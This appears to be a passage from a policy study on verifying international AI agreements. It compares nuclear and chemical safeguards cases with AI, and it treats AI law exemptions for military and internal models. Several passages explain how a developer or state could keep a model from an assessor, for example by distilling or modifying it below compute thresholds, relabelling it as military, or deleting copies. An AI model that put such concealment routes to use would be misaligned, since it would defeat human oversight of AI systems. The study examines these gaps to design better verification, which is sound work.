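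The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) describes the sorting of facilities as "solely an Indian determination". India's criteria included the national security significance of the materials and the location of the facility. Under those criteria, a reactor that only generates electricity could stay outside safeguards because of what is next to it. The United States seems to have had little influence over the civilian share. Days before the deal, Singh told lawmakers that civilian reactors would make up 65% of thermal capacity, and the United States accepted that share, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*.

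The ministry acknowledged that the line was hard to draw because India's weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". The same scientists and plants had served both, and India divided them on paper because the agreement required it.

India's most controversial exclusion was the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, which was not yet operating. The reactor, which makes plutonium as it runs, achieved its first sustained chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged this year that it "is out of safeguards", the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. An article in South Asian Voices (2026) on Pakistani fears says the reactor could produce 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 35 warheads. That is a worst case,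 not evidence that India is using the reactor this way. But the exclusion has lasted twenty years and now covers a working plant. An AI agreement that exempted "defence programs" would likewise exempt systems that did not exist when the parties signed.

### Military and national security clauses in AI law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed AI law in force, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved, including private contractors.

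The word "exclusively" narrows the clause. Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, keeps a system under the Act if it has both a military and a civilian purpose, and brings in a military system that someone later puts to civilian use. The clause also refers only to AI systems, meaning a model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable. It does not mention general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the Act. A company that sells a model in Europe should therefore keep its duties for that model even if a defence ministry builds a secret system on it. In the running example, the clause excludes C but is no basis for excluding B.

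The Act's rules on modified models would make C hard to see even without a military clause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats everything that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. Another organisation that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If B took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another organisation could use almost 10²⁵ operations to modify it without meeting the test. The Act presumes that a model trained from scratch with about that much computation poses systemic risk.

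Similarly, a developer who distills model B by training a small model on its outputs must count the computation used to generate those outputs, unless the data are public, but not the computation used to train B. The small model could gain much of B's skill and stay under the threshold for notifying the Commission. The Commission can still designate such a model as risky, but only if it knows the model exists.

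The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of "national defence" entirely. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. It has no testing body, so these exclusions do not currently restrict any assessor's access.

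Much the same is true of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 and confined to the non-military domain. The panel summarises existing research and cannot demand access to a model. Its mandate is better evidence of what governments will agree to, because nearly every state had a say in the panel's design and they left military systems out.

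### Whether EU law reaches a model that only its developer uses

The AI Act has no clause that explicitly includes or excludes models used only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act usually does cover them. The question matters because developers can use a model internally for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes, and a developer could choose never to release a model.

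For AI systems, Pistillo's case is fairly strong. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, and Article 3(11) defines that to include supply "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal programming agent seems to fit. But most systems carry few duties under the Act. The duties that would interest a capability assessor, such as testing for systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models, which Article 2(1)(a) brings under the Act when a provider places them "on the market".

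On the opposing reading, a model used only inside the company that developed it has not reached the market. Article 3(63) supports this by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 goes further, stating that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for a product or service to third parties and do not affect anyone's rights.

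Pistillo answers that, under another sentence of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Weights alone are of little use, so a company that wants to use a model internally will connect it to tools, data and computers, and the result is a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposing reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models and miss those built on the most capable ones.

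The argument about perverse results is persuasive as policy, but the argument from the text is weaker. Pistillo quotes the "purely internal processes" sentence only in a footnote, though it seems to limit the rule that the argument relies on. Pistillo says of a different recital, citing the EU's Court of Justice, that a recital cannot override an article. Applying that point here would weaken both sides, because the rule about building a model into a system is also in a recital. The argument would then depend on the words "placing on the market" alone. Pistillo suggests that these could cover any supply for use in a business, including the developer's own, but concedes that this would blur the difference between two terms that the Act keeps separate.

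The European Commission takes a middle position. In its view, a developer that uses a model internally has placed it on the market "at least if" the model is essential to something the developer supplies to others in the Union, or if the use affects people's rights there. The words "at least" leave room for broader coverage. Much depends on what counts as essential. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a programming agent built on the company's Gemini models, improved the efficiency of Google's data centres and of the process that trains Gemini itself. It may not count as essential, because Google could presumably have kept selling Gemini without it, at a higher cost. The case for coverage is much stronger if B writes most of the code for the next public assistant.

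Pistillo accepts two research exemptions in the EU AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so pretraining and fine-tuning do not trigger the Act by themselves. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer makes and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. By that standard, a small model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt, but a model that designs its own successor would not, because its work contributes to a product.

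The borrowed test does not handle scale well, as Pistillo acknowledges, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is also hard to establish, since a discovery about how models learn may look like science at first and be part of a commercial training run within months. A developer that wanted the exemption could describe B as a research model, and the evidence against that description would be in the developer's own usage records.

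Even Pistillo's broad reading does not cover B if only staff in California use it and nobody in the Union uses its output. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so this geographic gap may matter more in practice than the argument about recitals.

### American rules on internal and unreleased models

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, expressly covers internal models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another schedule they set.

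This gives a public authority regular information about unreleased models, and it is unclear whether the EU Act does the same. But the developer does the assessing and writes the summary, and the law does not require it to list its internal models or let anyone else test them. A developer with three internal models could describe their risks in general terms, and the office would have trouble telling if one had been left out. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which covers most of what the US Department of Defense might do with a model.

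An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary federal framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Even so, a deadline set relative to release never applies to a model that its developer keeps internal. The framework may have separate terms for internal or classified models, but outsiders cannot check. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

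### Following the label or following the capability

Governments have legitimate reasons to want exclusions. Inspectors who examine a military system may learn how to defeat it, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman's model describes. Sovereignty is another reason, and in the EU it is a legal constraint because the Union's treaties leave national security to the member states. The most practical argument is that states will stay out of a regime that requires too much of them. The nuclear-weapon states had no duty to accept any safeguards, and India accepted them on eight more reactors. It is unknown whether India would have conceded more under pressure, because the United States settled for the share India had announced.

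One base model can serve both civilian and military users, so a boundary between them may depend on how a model is labelled rather than on what it can do. India's mixed nuclear program had the same problem, but its physical form limited the damage, because everyone knew which eight reactors were outside safeguards, where they were and how much power they could produce. Uranium used in a submarine is also missing from the civilian stock, and inspectors can measure it when it comes back. But if the developer gives the defence ministry a copy of B, the developer still has B, so nothing is missing from any inventory and the assessor has no reason to think that C exists.

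The existing rules would treat the two hidden lineages as follows, if each rule applied in the country concerned.

| Rule | B, the internal successor | C, the defence ministry's version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed. Probably covered if it is essential to a product sold in the Union | Outside, if its use is exclusively military |
| Council of Europe convention | Unclear. Staff use may or may not mean "made available for use" | Outside, as national defence |
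| California's SB 53 | Covered through the developer's own risk summaries | Largely outside |
| US voluntary framework | Not reached before a planned release | Not reached, since nobody plans to release it |

The EU's word "exclusively" guards against relabelling better than anything else in these texts. As long as civilian staff still use B for commercial work, the state cannot exempt it by pointing to C. The state could move B's whole team into the defence ministry, but it would then have to give up B's help with the public assistant or conceal it. That may deter some transfers, though probably not of a model that a government considers decisive.

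For C itself, paragraph 14 suggests a compromise that no AI law has tried. The state would tell the assessor that an exempt system exists, which lineage it comes from and how much computation went into it, but not its purpose. The assessor would learn less than from a test but much more than if the state said nothing. In the worked example based on Dye's model, a state gains from hiding a model only because the assessor cannot tell whether the state has one.

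If the state admitted that C descends from B, it would also point the assessor to B, which is itself above the trigger. The assessor could then establish, without seeing C, that the state had crossed the threshold. So if an agreement can cover only one of the two, the internal model is the better choice, provided that military systems start from civilian ones. If a defence ministry pretrained its own base model, the assessor would have no civilian ancestor to test.

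## Nuclear case records: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran

Comprehensive safeguards agreements required Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran to declare their whole nuclear inventory, whereas nuclear-weapon states can choose which facilities to list. Iraq, North Korea and Iran left things out of their declarations. South Africa seems to have declared everything, but this was hard to confirm because it had already destroyed most of the records of its bomb program. These cases apply to AI only by analogy.

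### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. They reported no violations. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other parts of Tuwaitha and elsewhere in the country, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

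After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 required it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect both known and suspected sites. The first team arrived in May 1991. Iraq described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed that its huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets did not fit that description.

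After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried outside Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. In late June, guards kept the second team out of a military camp while nearly a hundred vehicles carried the equipment out through a rear exit. Two inspectors spotted the convoy from a water tower, and two others chased it by car and photographed the loads.

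| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared or admitted | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | No weapons-usable material | The Security Council had demanded a declaration |
| 27 April | Some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA | No inspection yet |
| 7 July | Three methods of enrichment | Inspectors had photographed the convoy |
| 14 October | Research on building a weapon | Inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad |
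| 21 October | The Al Atheer site was built to serve the weapons work | Weapons experts were inspecting suspected sites |

The July declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Each later declaration was fuller than the one before but still incomplete. On 12 September, Iraq's representative told the IAEA's Board of Governors that Iraq had submitted all the information requested, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's non-compliance with its safeguards obligations* (1991). Within two weeks, inspectors in Baghdad found a progress report on an implosion weapon, along with payrolls and organisation charts that showed how large the program was.

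Iraq had also cheated inside the buildings it declared. According to the Board's record, Iraq made 3 grams of plutonium by irradiating 46 uranium pins in a facility under safeguards. The amount was tiny, and Germany's representative said the agency might have exempted it if Iraq had reported it.

Even with exceptional powers, the inspectors needed years to learn the full extent of Iraq's nuclear work. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had begun a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley 2023), a former inspector's account, the IAEA could thoroughly document by 2003 that Iraq had no nuclear program left, but the United States invaded anyway.

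An AI assessor could not count on comparable powers. Canada's representative told the Board in 1991 that Iraq's defeat had allowed the agency to gather more authority than it might have in a future case.

### How North Korea's own samples contradicted it

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, the inventory that inspections start from. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, and said all of this came from damaged fuel rods and was separated in 1990. The inspectors tested this account by measuring material that North Korea had shown them.

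Some of the uranium in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the mixture of isotopes depends on how long the fuel was there. A reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium by dissolving the fuel, which leaves liquid waste containing a little plutonium. The extracted plutonium and the plutonium in the waste must have the same mixture if they came from the same fuel. North Korea's plutonium and waste samples did not match, so it must have had some plutonium, and some waste, that it had not shown to the inspectors.

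The inspectors could also date the separation. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which resets the clock. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one campaign, every sample would have been the same age. But traces that inspectors wiped from the plant's equipment pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

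The measurements showed that the declared history was false, but not how much plutonium was missing, because these ratios are the same for a gram as for a kilogram. Outside estimates ran as high as one or two bombs' worth.

The undeclared waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites near the Yongbyon nuclear centre, one of which North Korea had disguised with soil and trees. North Korea said that both sites were military and refused access, although its safeguards agreement did not exempt sites for being military.

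In February 1993, nine months after the initial report, the IAEA demanded a special inspection. The agency can request this kind of additional visit, possibly to an undeclared place, when it lacks the information it needs to do its job. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance in April and reported it to the Security Council.

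The inspectors never got to examine the waste. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the fuel's history. It then froze its plants under a deal with the United States that put off the question of the two sites. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA now monitors the country from outside. UN News (2025) reported that the agency believed reprocessing had likely resumed at the Radiochemical Laboratory, the plant whose past the inspectors had been trying to reconstruct.

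The IAEA's measurements quickly showed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. An AI assessor that proved a declaration incomplete would likewise need the parties to act on the finding.

### South Africa's operating records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. *The Annual Report for 1991* (IAEA, 1992) records that the agency's General Conference of all member states then asked the director general to verify "the completeness of the inventory" of the country's nuclear installations and material. South Africa had a stock of highly enriched uranium and the plant that had made it, so other governments wanted to know whether it had declared all of the uranium.

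In March 1993, more than a year and a half after joining the treaty, South Africa revealed that the uranium had been in bombs. Kelley counts seven nuclear explosive devices, which the government had secretly dismantled by 1991. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to declare the material it had, not how it had used that material in the past, so the initial declaration could be complete without mentioning the bombs.

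IAEA inspectors calculated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's enrichment plant could have produced. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant leaves in either the enriched product or the depleted uranium left over. The inspectors used years of operating records to add up the uranium-235 that had gone in, subtracted the amount in the depleted uranium, and compared the result with the declared stock. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After more work on the records and the depleted uranium, the IAEA concluded in September 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made, given the uncertainties in the data.

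Those uncertainties can be large enough to matter. Suppose a plant has left behind 200 tonnes of depleted uranium, and inspectors can measure its average uranium-235 content only to within 0.01 percentage points. Their estimates of the uranium-235 in the depleted uranium and in the enriched product could then each be off by 20 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb.

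In Kelley's account, accounting for South Africa's nuclear material was well within the agency's capability, but verifying the development and destruction of its weapons was not, and South Africa had destroyed most of the relevant records. A few specialists pieced the history together during cooperative visits. The first of Kelley's six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that evidence should not be destroyed before it can be analysed thoroughly.

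South Africa probably hid nothing, since it invited the inspectors in and no contrary evidence has emerged in three decades. But this judgement relies partly on trust, because the calculations alone could not rule out a small hidden stock.

### Iran's undeclared locations

Iran's declared program was large and, until 2021, under close inspection. The IAEA Board's non-compliance finding in June 2025 arose from a dispute over older work at places Iran had never declared. In 2018 Israel revealed that it had taken an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran, and the next year the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material. The IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors visited three of four suspected locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran had cleared the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, too thoroughly for sampling.

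*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) explains how the agency connected the sites. Varamin was a small, secret uranium conversion plant. Iran emptied it in late 2003 and early 2004, sorted the equipment by contamination and usefulness, and shipped it away in containers. From 2009 to 2018, Iran kept material or equipment from the old program in a warehouse at Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues favour a hard line on Iran and used their analysis to call for referral to the Security Council, but the Board's text supports the main points.

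The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes the agency's conclusion that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three sites were part of a "structured" program that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside safeguards. More than twenty years after the main work at these sites, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance.

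Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that nobody had produced evidence of diversion to military purposes. This is not very persuasive from a state that cleaned the sites before inspectors could examine them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* makes a better point in Iran's favour, that the findings do not indicate whether Iran intends to build weapons.

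Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding, and the United States soon joined. Both attacked again in February 2026. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year, then voted 23 to 3 to do so in September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the Board's resolution, can veto them.

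The IAEA knows much more about what Iran had just before the 2025 attacks than about what it has now. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9. The agency cannot confirm the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, count Iran's centrifuges, or establish whether enrichment has stopped. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the Bushehr power plant. The agency can also monitor sites by satellite, and images have shown vehicles moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its enriched uranium.

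Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The declaration alerted the IAEA to the plant's existence, but it is of little use for verification until Iran admits inspectors.

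Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports this argument, since a state whose declared plants have been bombed has reason to fear showing what is left. But the threat does not explain why Iran emptied Varamin two decades before the bombing, or why in February 2021 it stopped applying the agreement that had given inspectors wider access.

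### From declared material to the state as a whole

Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether a state had diverted anything from the stock it had declared. That year, Canada's representative argued that the rules in INFCIRC/153 were not to blame for Iraq's conduct. The rules already covered both declared and undeclared material, but the IAEA had no practice of looking for undeclared material and lacked the information to do it well.

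The completeness standard grew out of these cases. The General Conference asked about the completeness of South Africa's inventory in September 1991, while the Board was still dealing with Iraq. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections, and in 1995 it endorsed the aim of verifying the correctness and completeness of declarations. The Board's 2025 resolution on Iran also uses the words "correctness" and "completeness".

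Special inspections proved too confrontational for regular use. Kelley counts only two, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The Romanian case was easy because a new government had asked for help in exposing its predecessor's secret. Kelley argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right to special inspections by not exercising it. The agency often prefers "transparency visits", which a state can present as voluntary. This makes diplomatic trouble less likely, but the state can refuse.

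The IAEA needed a way to gain access without accusing a state. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to describe every building on a nuclear site, including those it says have no nuclear material. Under that rule Iraq would have had to account for the other three quarters of Tuwaitha. The state must also report uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, some research that uses no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. Inspectors used this "complementary access", as the IAEA calls it, to reach Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan.

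International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin about sixteen years after Iran had cleaned the site. They used environmental sampling, which the agency adopted widely in the 1990s. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any uranium or plutonium particles on it.

The agency also began to use more outside information, such as satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments. It now combines all of this to evaluate the state as a whole. If a state applies the protocol, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all of that state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The June 2026 report says that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material.

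Outside information can mislead, however. Before the 2003 invasion, the IAEA received documents purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and it found that they were forged. The governments best able to supply intelligence on a rival often have the strongest motive to accuse it. An inspectorate that accepts tips therefore needs enough expertise of its own to recognize false ones.

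### What transfers to AI

Nuclear accounting relies on conservation. Material that enters a plant must leave it, remain there or be measured as a loss, so a gap in the books is a reason to investigate. Model weights are not conserved, because a developer can copy lineage B without using anything up and delete a copy without leaving a residue. Chip time offers a partial substitute, since a chip cannot spend the same hour training B and doing something else. Compute accounting, which compares what a cluster could have computed with what its declared uses explain, is the nearest counterpart to a material balance.

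The inspectors' reasoning in the North Korean case applies to AI better than their chemistry does. They compared several kinds of evidence that had to agree if the declared history was true. An AI assessor could similarly check whether a model's training logs, electricity use, chip-hours and training data are consistent. However, a state can edit its log files, which makes them less reliable than evidence based on the fixed decay rate of plutonium-241. The comparison is much stronger if it includes records the state doesn't control, such as a foreign chip supplier's sales records.

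Large buildings and organisations should leave similar evidence in nuclear and AI programs. The electricity supply at Tarmiya exposed the site because it did not match the declared use, and a large AI cluster also needs a lot of power. Payrolls and organisation charts in Baghdad revealed the scale of a program whose equipment Iraq had buried in the desert. A state could delete every copy of B before an inspection, but it would still have trouble explaining a year of work by several hundred engineers.

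The Additional Protocol's rule on buildings suggests that a developer should have to describe all its large clusters and training runs, including those it considers irrelevant. An assessor who sees only the declared model is like the inspectors at Tuwaitha. South Africa's experience suggests that an AI agreement should require developers to preserve records from the day they sign it. Developers routinely discard checkpoints and logs, so a cooperative state could otherwise be unable to prove that its declaration was complete.

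The IAEA also changed when states must declare a new facility. Under the original rule, a state normally had to supply design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires states to start supplying it when they decide to build. An equivalent AI rule would require training runs to be declared when the developer approves them. This would make it harder for a state to secretly improve a model between declaration dates, provided the rule covered fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

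Speed is the biggest obstacle to applying the nuclear experience to AI. The IAEA demanded a special inspection nine months after North Korea's initial report, which was fast by its standards, and found Iran non-compliant about six years after first asking about Iran's sites. An AI developer can train and replace a model in less time than either of these took. Assessors might reach a correct finding about B only after the developer had used it to build a stronger model.

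### Why the cases cannot give a detection rate

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are known violators because someone discovered their undeclared programs. Calculating how often inspectors detect such programs would also require knowing how many they have missed. The three known cases are equally consistent with a detection rate of 100% if inspectors missed no others, 50% if they missed three, and 20% if they missed twelve.

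The sample also makes detection look faster than it is. A program that stays secret for forty years doesn't appear in the record until the fortieth year, if ever, so the average delay in the known cases is probably too short. The recorded methods of concealment are biased too, since they are the ones that failed. Lavisan-Shian shows that a thorough clean-up can defeat sampling. Inspectors went there because they had other evidence about the site. They would not have known to visit an equally clean site that had left no other trace.

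Not all of these cases were successes for inspection. Routine inspections missed Iraq's program, and it took a war to expose it. Inspectors investigated Iran's old sites after a foreign intelligence service stole an archive. North Korea is the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements supplied the first strong evidence that the declaration was false, and even there the inspectors relied on American satellites to locate the suspected waste.

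Inspectors' findings can be tested with less bias when a country opens up for reasons unrelated to those findings, as Iraq did twice. After the 1991 war, a very large nuclear program came to light that inspectors had missed. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no active nuclear program, as the IAEA had reported. The agency did much better the second time, but it also had far more access than it gets in most countries, and two tests in one country are too few to estimate how often inspectors are right.

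An AI regime could produce better evidence by testing itself. A cooperating party could conduct a training run in secret, tell only a neutral referee, and see whether the assessor found it. Repeated trials would measure the detection rate but probably overestimate it, since a state hiding a program it considered decisive would try harder to avoid detection than a volunteer would.

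## Chemical case records: Syria, Libya and the limits of destroying what was declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations and monitors the destruction. Syria and Libya both declared stockpiles but secretly kept other weapons. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of everything the government had declared, and many people concluded that the weapons were gone. Like the nuclear cases, these cases apply to AI only by analogy.

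### How chemical declarations work

A state has 30 days after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention to declare all the chemical weapons it owns or holds, with their locations and quantities, and any plant that has made them since 1946. It must also submit a plan for destroying them. The state writes the inventory itself, but inspectors compare it with what they find in each store, take samples, and stay for the destruction. In November 2025 the OPCW's director-general reminded members that the convention gives declaring states and inspectors separate roles, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

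A second set of declarations covers civilian industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Governments report each year on plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them.

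### Syria's declaration and its twenty amendments

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention about three weeks later, under threat of American air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites (*OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, al-bab, 2025) and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

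The OPCW and the United Nations jointly ran the removal of Syria's declared chemicals during the civil war. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for it, and that many also helped in kind. The chemicals left Syria in 2014 and were destroyed on an American ship and at plants in several countries. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

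In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which interviewed officials, studied documents and took samples to resolve gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. The team and its successor, the Office of Special Missions, have raised 26 "outstanding issues". According to OPCW reports from early 2026, 7 have been resolved, and the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. One issue concerned a plant that Syria had declared but said it had never used to produce weapons. The team had gathered evidence that Syria made nerve agents there or loaded them into munitions. This suggested that agents were missing from Syria's declared stock, much as samples from North Korea suggested that it had undeclared plutonium.

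Syria responded by amending its declaration. It had done so 17 times by September 2021 (*Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021) and 20 times by October 2024 (Abdulghany, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). As in Iraq in 1991, each new version admitted something that the last had left out. Uzumcu complained in 2016 that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". The matter was still unsettled in November 2020, after 86 monthly reports and more than 20 meetings (*'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons*, 2020). In 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed the next round of talks.

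Some of the omissions may have been honest mistakes, because Syria compiled its declaration in weeks, during a war, and the program was decades old. Mistakes might explain a missing laboratory, but they do not explain well why Syria omitted large amounts of nerve agent and kept changing its answers.

The strongest evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete came from chemical attacks. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah twice in March 2017. Syria had either kept some sarin or resumed making it, so its declaration was incomplete either way. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose everything else it had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote and hold office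 in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and its government gave up nothing important in response for more than three years.

Investigators might never discover an undeclared AI model this way. A sarin attack leaves bomb fragments and chemical traces that they can collect, but a developer that uses lineage B to write code and design experiments leaves no comparable evidence outside its own buildings.

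### What a new government let inspectors find

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began work in Syria in March 2025. The teams knew of 26 declared locations and had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. War in the region had forced them to leave for several weeks, but even allowing for that, a first visit to all the suspected sites would take roughly five more years at that pace.

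The largest find came in May 2026, at undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. The OPCW reported dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, says there were more than 70 munitions and that the teams also found ingredients for sarin. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

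In June the new government formally added to Syria's declaration a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and two storage sites. The disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu listed these additions in a September briefing to the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). At the same meeting the American representative described the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction as empty. The cache therefore proves that Assad's government hid weapons and the means to make more, but not how much nerve agent was left. Separate samples from buried barrels did contain chemical warfare agents.

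Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, a search team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). On 23 November, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, the state news agency reported in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* ("Syria dismantles the legacy of chemical weapons") (Shatta, 2026).

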